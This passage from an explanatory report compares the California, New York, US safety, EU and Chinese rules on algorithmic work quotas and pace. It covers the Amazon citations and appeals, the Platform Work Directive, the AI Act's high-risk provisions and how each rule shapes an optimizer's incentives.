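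A New York worker who suspects a violation can also request 90 days of their own speed data and the combined data of similar colleagues, as Insurance Journal's *New York Law Protecting Warehouse Workers From 'Unreasonable Quotas' Goes Into Effect* (2023) explains. The employer must provide both within 14 days. With these records and the dated notices of each change, workers could check whether their target follows the average, which the members of the European Parliament who visited Amazon couldn't establish. But only the state can enforce the New York law in court, through civil or criminal penalties. In California, workers can sue for an order that makes the employer comply.

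Neither law requires a firm to have quotas, as the law firm Fisher Phillips points out to employers in *Weakened Warehouse Worker Protection Act Still Packs Punch for Certain New York* (2023). A scanner that shows pickers the next order line as soon as they finish the last one sets a pace without a quota, as long as nobody disciplines them for falling behind.

In May 2024, California's Labor Commissioner cited Amazon for $5,901,700 over two warehouses, in Moreno Valley and Redlands. 404 Media counted 59,017 alleged violations at $100 each. They affected nearly 3,000 workers between October 2023 and March 2024, so the penalty comes to about $2,000 per worker. Amazon replied that it has no fixed quotas, because it evaluates people over a long period and against their colleagues. The commissioner's office answered that work is subject to a quota if people must do it at a specified speed or face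 discipline.

Whether a rule that flags the slowest 5% of workers counts as a quota matters beyond these two sites. Nobody can know the required speed in advance under such a rule, because it depends on how fast everyone else works. If the rule isn't a quota, a firm can avoid the law by replacing its fixed targets with rankings, which push the pace up at least as strongly. If it is a quota, the firm could probably comply by disclosing the rule and the latest cut-off speed.

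The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Labor Commissioner Cites Amazon Nearly $6 Million for Violating California’s Warehouse Quotas* (2024) bases the fines on missing written notices, though Fortune (2024) reported them as a response to dangerous overwork. The state didn't have to prove that anyone worked too fast. Amazon appealed and was waiting for a hearing in mid-2024, the latest stage reported (KQED, *California Fines Amazon Nearly $6 Million for Breaking Warehouse Worker Safety Rules*).

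### Pace as a safety hazard

Regulators can also treat a fast pace as a danger in itself, but American law makes this hard. Congress cancelled a federal ergonomics standard in 2001, so OSHA has to rely on employers' general duty to keep workplaces free of recognized hazards. To prove a violation, it must show that the hazard exists, that the employer or the industry recognizes it, that it is likely to cause death or serious harm, and that a feasible remedy would reduce it.

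In December 2024, OSHA and Amazon settled ergonomics cases at ten sites without a ruling on whether the pace of work was dangerous. OSHA withdrew all but one of the citations, and Amazon agreed to pay $145,000 and take ergonomic measures at the warehouses that federal OSHA oversees. The settlement did not limit the pace of work.

Washington State's own safety agency, the Department of Labor & Industries, addressed the pace of work more directly. It inspected Amazon's warehouse in Kent and found that 10 of the 12 processes it evaluated created a serious hazard for backs, shoulders, wrists or knees. *Amazon cited for unsafe work practices at Kent fulfillment center* (Washington State Department of Labor & Industries, 2022) attributes the added risk to repetitive lifting, carrying and twisting at too fast a pace. The department proposed a $60,000 fine for a "willful" violation, meaning it believed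 Amazon knew of the danger. It also cited two inspections in DuPont and one in Sumner, and in 2023 it proposed a further $85,800 fine for a warehouse in Spokane.

The state's evidence came mainly from ergonomists and doctors. Harrison, Rempel and Harris-Adamson (2023), who submitted a declaration for the state, had visited the Kent building, where Amazon tested its AutoFlow staffing program in 2019. The department also argued that training couldn't solve the problem. In a citation about drivers at Sumner, quoted in The Columbian, it wrote that the pace left too little time to lift properly or accept help loading the vans. If that is right, a firm can't offset a fast schedule by teaching safe methods that workers have too little time to use.

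Amazon disputed the citations, and in July 2024, after a year-long hearing, Judge Stephen Pfeifer of the state's Board of Industrial Insurance Appeals dismissed all four citations from DuPont, Kent and Sumner. According to *Judge clears Amazon in high-profile warehouse safety probe* (2024), by the retail trade association Washington Retail, the judge found Amazon's safety programs robust and saw no substantial link between high injury rates and specific jobs. The full board upheld the dismissal in October, which is the latest reported ruling. The state would appeal, according to HR Grapevine's *Courtroom win for Amazon over safety, but Superior Court appeal coming* (2024).

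The ruling is a serious setback for the claim that Amazon's pace is dangerous, because a neutral judge heard both sides' experts at length. It doesn't establish that the pace is safe, since the state had the burden of proof, and injury records from one building can rarely meet that burden. A warehouse with 1,400 full-time workers and Amazon's 2024 injury rate has about 87 recorded injuries a year. If a faster pace raised the risk by 20%, it would have about 104 the next year, but a difference of 17 could easily arise by chance. Ergonomists avoid this problem by measuring the strain of each movement, but then a judge has to accept strain as evidence of a hazard.

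If a firm has to slow down during a long appeal and then wins, it has lost output needlessly. But if it is allowed to wait and then loses, its workers may already have suffered injuries that can't be undone. Amazon asked the board to let it postpone the required changes at Kent until the case was over. The Washington State Department of Labor & Industries (2023) opposed the request, arguing that Amazon hadn't shown that workers would be spared serious injuries during the delay. The board had refused a similar request involving DuPont in 2021.

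### Europe's Platform Work Directive

The Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, is the European Union's main law on automated management and covers people who work through platforms such as Uber and Deliveroo. It bars platforms from using automated systems in any way that puts undue pressure on workers or otherwise endangers their safety or their physical and mental health. Platforms must also assess whether these systems could cause accidents, strain injuries or psychological harm, and take preventive measures.

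The directive's ban comes closer than any American quota law to limiting the optimizer itself, because it applies to whatever the software does, with or without a quota. But the directive doesn't define "undue". A court could compare the workers' strain with a safe physical limit or with their strain under an ordinary schedule, and its ruling could depend on which it chose. The ban also protects only people who are legally employees. The directive's best-known rule therefore matters for pace too, because it presumes that a platform employs the people whose work it controls unless the platform proves otherwise.

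Other parts of the directive protect self-employed people too. Platforms must tell them how automated systems evaluate their performance, and only a human can decide to suspend or dismiss someone. The second rule covers the most drastic penalties for refusing work but not smaller ones. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes Human Rights Watch research in a dozen countries, in which drivers said they accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings. A human reviewer would see a suspension but probably wouldn't notice an algorithm sending slightly worse offers after each refusal.

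The directive also bans platforms from processing data about workers' emotional or psychological state, and from using personal data to predict union activity. A dispatch system trained on which offers drivers accept could still exploit their need for money without that data. The ban on emotional and psychological data could stop a platform from using stress sensors to schedule breaks, the way Niu and Schulte's simulated robots did.

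Member states had until December 2, 2026, to write these rules into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so on time, according to an EUobserver count reported in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli had counted three, not including Lithuania. About ten more states had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic already met parts of the directive. Eight states, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. A directive generally binds private companies only through national law, so in most of the EU a courier can't yet rely on the ban on undue pressure in a case against a platform.

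Authorities have acted under older laws. In 2020, a court in Bologna ruled against a Deliveroo system that reduced riders' access to shifts after they missed work, even if they had been ill or on strike. In August 2026, Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for using automated systems to dismiss drivers suspected of wrongdoing. The fine was more than a hundred times California's penalty against Amazon. Neither European decision limited how fast anyone had to work.

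### The AI Act and the Quality Jobs Act

Ordinary warehouses fall outside the Platform Work Directive, but the EU's AI Act covers some of their software. It classifies AI as high-risk if employers use it to decide on promotion or dismissal, to monitor and evaluate workers, or to allocate tasks based on individual behavior or personal traits. Suppliers must manage the risks of these systems and design them for human oversight. Employers must tell workers before putting a system into use and assign people to oversee it.

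These duties were to apply from August 2, 2026, but a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2, 2027. The Omnibus also took machinery out of the act's directly applicable high-risk rules. Ståhl and Romani (2026) object in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* that this leaves the safeguards for systems such as automatic brakes on forklifts unsettled, because the European Commission has until August 2028 to move them into machinery law.

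Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI that infers workers' emotions from biometric data such as facial expressions, except for medical or safety reasons. The act doesn't count fatigue as an emotion, so a firm may still use heart rates to detect tired workers. The ban doesn't regulate whether the firm then gives them a break or only delays the next heavy order until they can handle it.

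The act's coverage also depends on how the software works. An if-then rule written entirely by people is not AI under the act, so a simple timer can set a punishing pace without being classed as high-risk. A scheduler that assigns orders only by location might also avoid that classification, because location isn't a personal trait. Yet a scheduler can raise picks per hour without any data on workload, as Smit's time-only policy did. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) describes a similar gap in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, because a system can handle personal data correctly while imposing unreasonable targets.

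The Commission wants to close some of these gaps with a Quality Jobs Act, which it plans to propose in December 2026. It had not published the text by December 1, when EFBWW, a federation of construction unions, joined a rally in Brussels for stronger rules. *The EU Quality Jobs Act* (Angene, 2026) lists five priority areas: algorithmic management, health and safety, subcontracting, fair digital and green transitions, and enforcement. Aloisi and De Stefano want employers to assess risks to health and autonomy before introducing a system, and to suspend systems that cause harm.

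Any new duties are probably years away. The Commission proposed the Platform Work Directive in December 2021, and the deadline for national laws to implement it was five years later. At the same speed, the Quality Jobs Act would apply in workplaces around the end of 2031.

Employers object to another layer of rules. Lilliehöök, in *Competitiveness and quality jobs go hand in hand?*, writes for the Confederation of Swedish Enterprise that the act must focus on simplification, competitiveness and respect for national labor market models. In Sweden, unions and employers set many working conditions by collective agreement, and an EU rule could displace limits that suit a particular industry better. This argument is stronger in countries where such agreements cover most workers.

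The objection about competitiveness depends on whether consultation and limits greatly reduce output. Aloisi and De Stefano cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, in which consulting workers preserved the productivity gains from new technology and improved job quality. Three firms can show that this is possible, but not how often it happens. Consultation and limits are also likely to reduce output more where harm to workers is a means of raising it rather than a side effect.

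### China's rule against the strictest algorithm

Under China's 2021 guidance, food delivery platforms should "take the middle" of what their algorithms produce, rather than use the "strictest algorithm", when they set order numbers, punctuality rates and time online. They should also relax delivery times where appropriate.

Suppose three methods estimate 28, 34 and 40 minutes for the same delivery. Using the middle estimate instead of the strictest, as the guidance does, gives the rider six more minutes. But if all three methods learn from riders' recent speeds, and hurried riding shortens every estimate by 10%, the middle estimate falls to about 31 minutes. The rule gives riders some slack at any one time but doesn't stop the limits from tightening as riders speed up. Meituan's published method is more generous than the guidance because it uses the longest of four times.

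The guidance sets no fine of its own. Binding rules on recommendation algorithms followed in March 2022. Platforms that schedule workers must now protect those workers' pay and rest, and improve the algorithms that govern orders, hours and penalties, but the rules don't set the time allowed for a delivery.

### Targets, information, decisions and outcomes

The laws differ in which part of the system they regulate.

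| Rule | Target | Information | Decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York quota laws | No quotas that prevent breaks | Written quotas, speed data on request | No discipline for missing unlawful quotas | In California, high injury rates can prompt an investigation |
| US safety law | No limit on pace | Injury records | No rule | Employers must remove recognized hazards |
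| Platform Work Directive | No undue pressure from software | How software judges workers | Humans decide on suspension and dismissal | Platforms must prevent risks to health |
| AI Act | No limit on pace | Notice before use | Human oversight | Suppliers must manage risks |
| China's 2021 guidance | Not the strictest result | No rule | No rule | No rule |

California's $100 penalty for a missing notice is the same at any pace of work, so it gives an optimizer no reason to slow down, unlike the worked model's charge for each fast week. The notice could still help indirectly if workers use it to challenge a quota. Human approval of dismissals also affects pace only indirectly, because an optimizer may issue thousands of assignments before anyone considers dismissing a worker.

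A penalty for harmful outcomes would directly change the optimizer's incentive, whether the harm came from a learned policy, a planner or a manager's quota. But the Washington case shows how hard it is to prove that pace caused an injury, and a penalty based on recorded injuries would also reward firms for discouraging reports. Limits on measured strain would partly avoid both problems, but none of these laws sets a numerical limit of this kind.

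The enforcement record can't show whether any of these laws has reduced injuries or slowed the pace of work. Amazon's warehouse injury rate has fallen since AB 701 took effect, but that rate is national and most states had no quota law, so the fall is very weak evidence that the law reduced injuries.

A better test would compare warehouses in California with similar ones in states without quota laws, before and after 2022. If the injury rate fell from 8 to 6.5 in California and from 8 to 7 elsewhere, the law could account for at most the extra half-point drop. Researchers would also have to check whether firms moved heavy work to other states, whether workers who knew their rights reported more injuries, and which employers complied. If California's allegations are correct, two of the largest warehouses covered by AB 701 were still not giving workers written quotas two years after it took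 effect. A study that found no change there would reflect weak compliance rather than the effect of written quotas.
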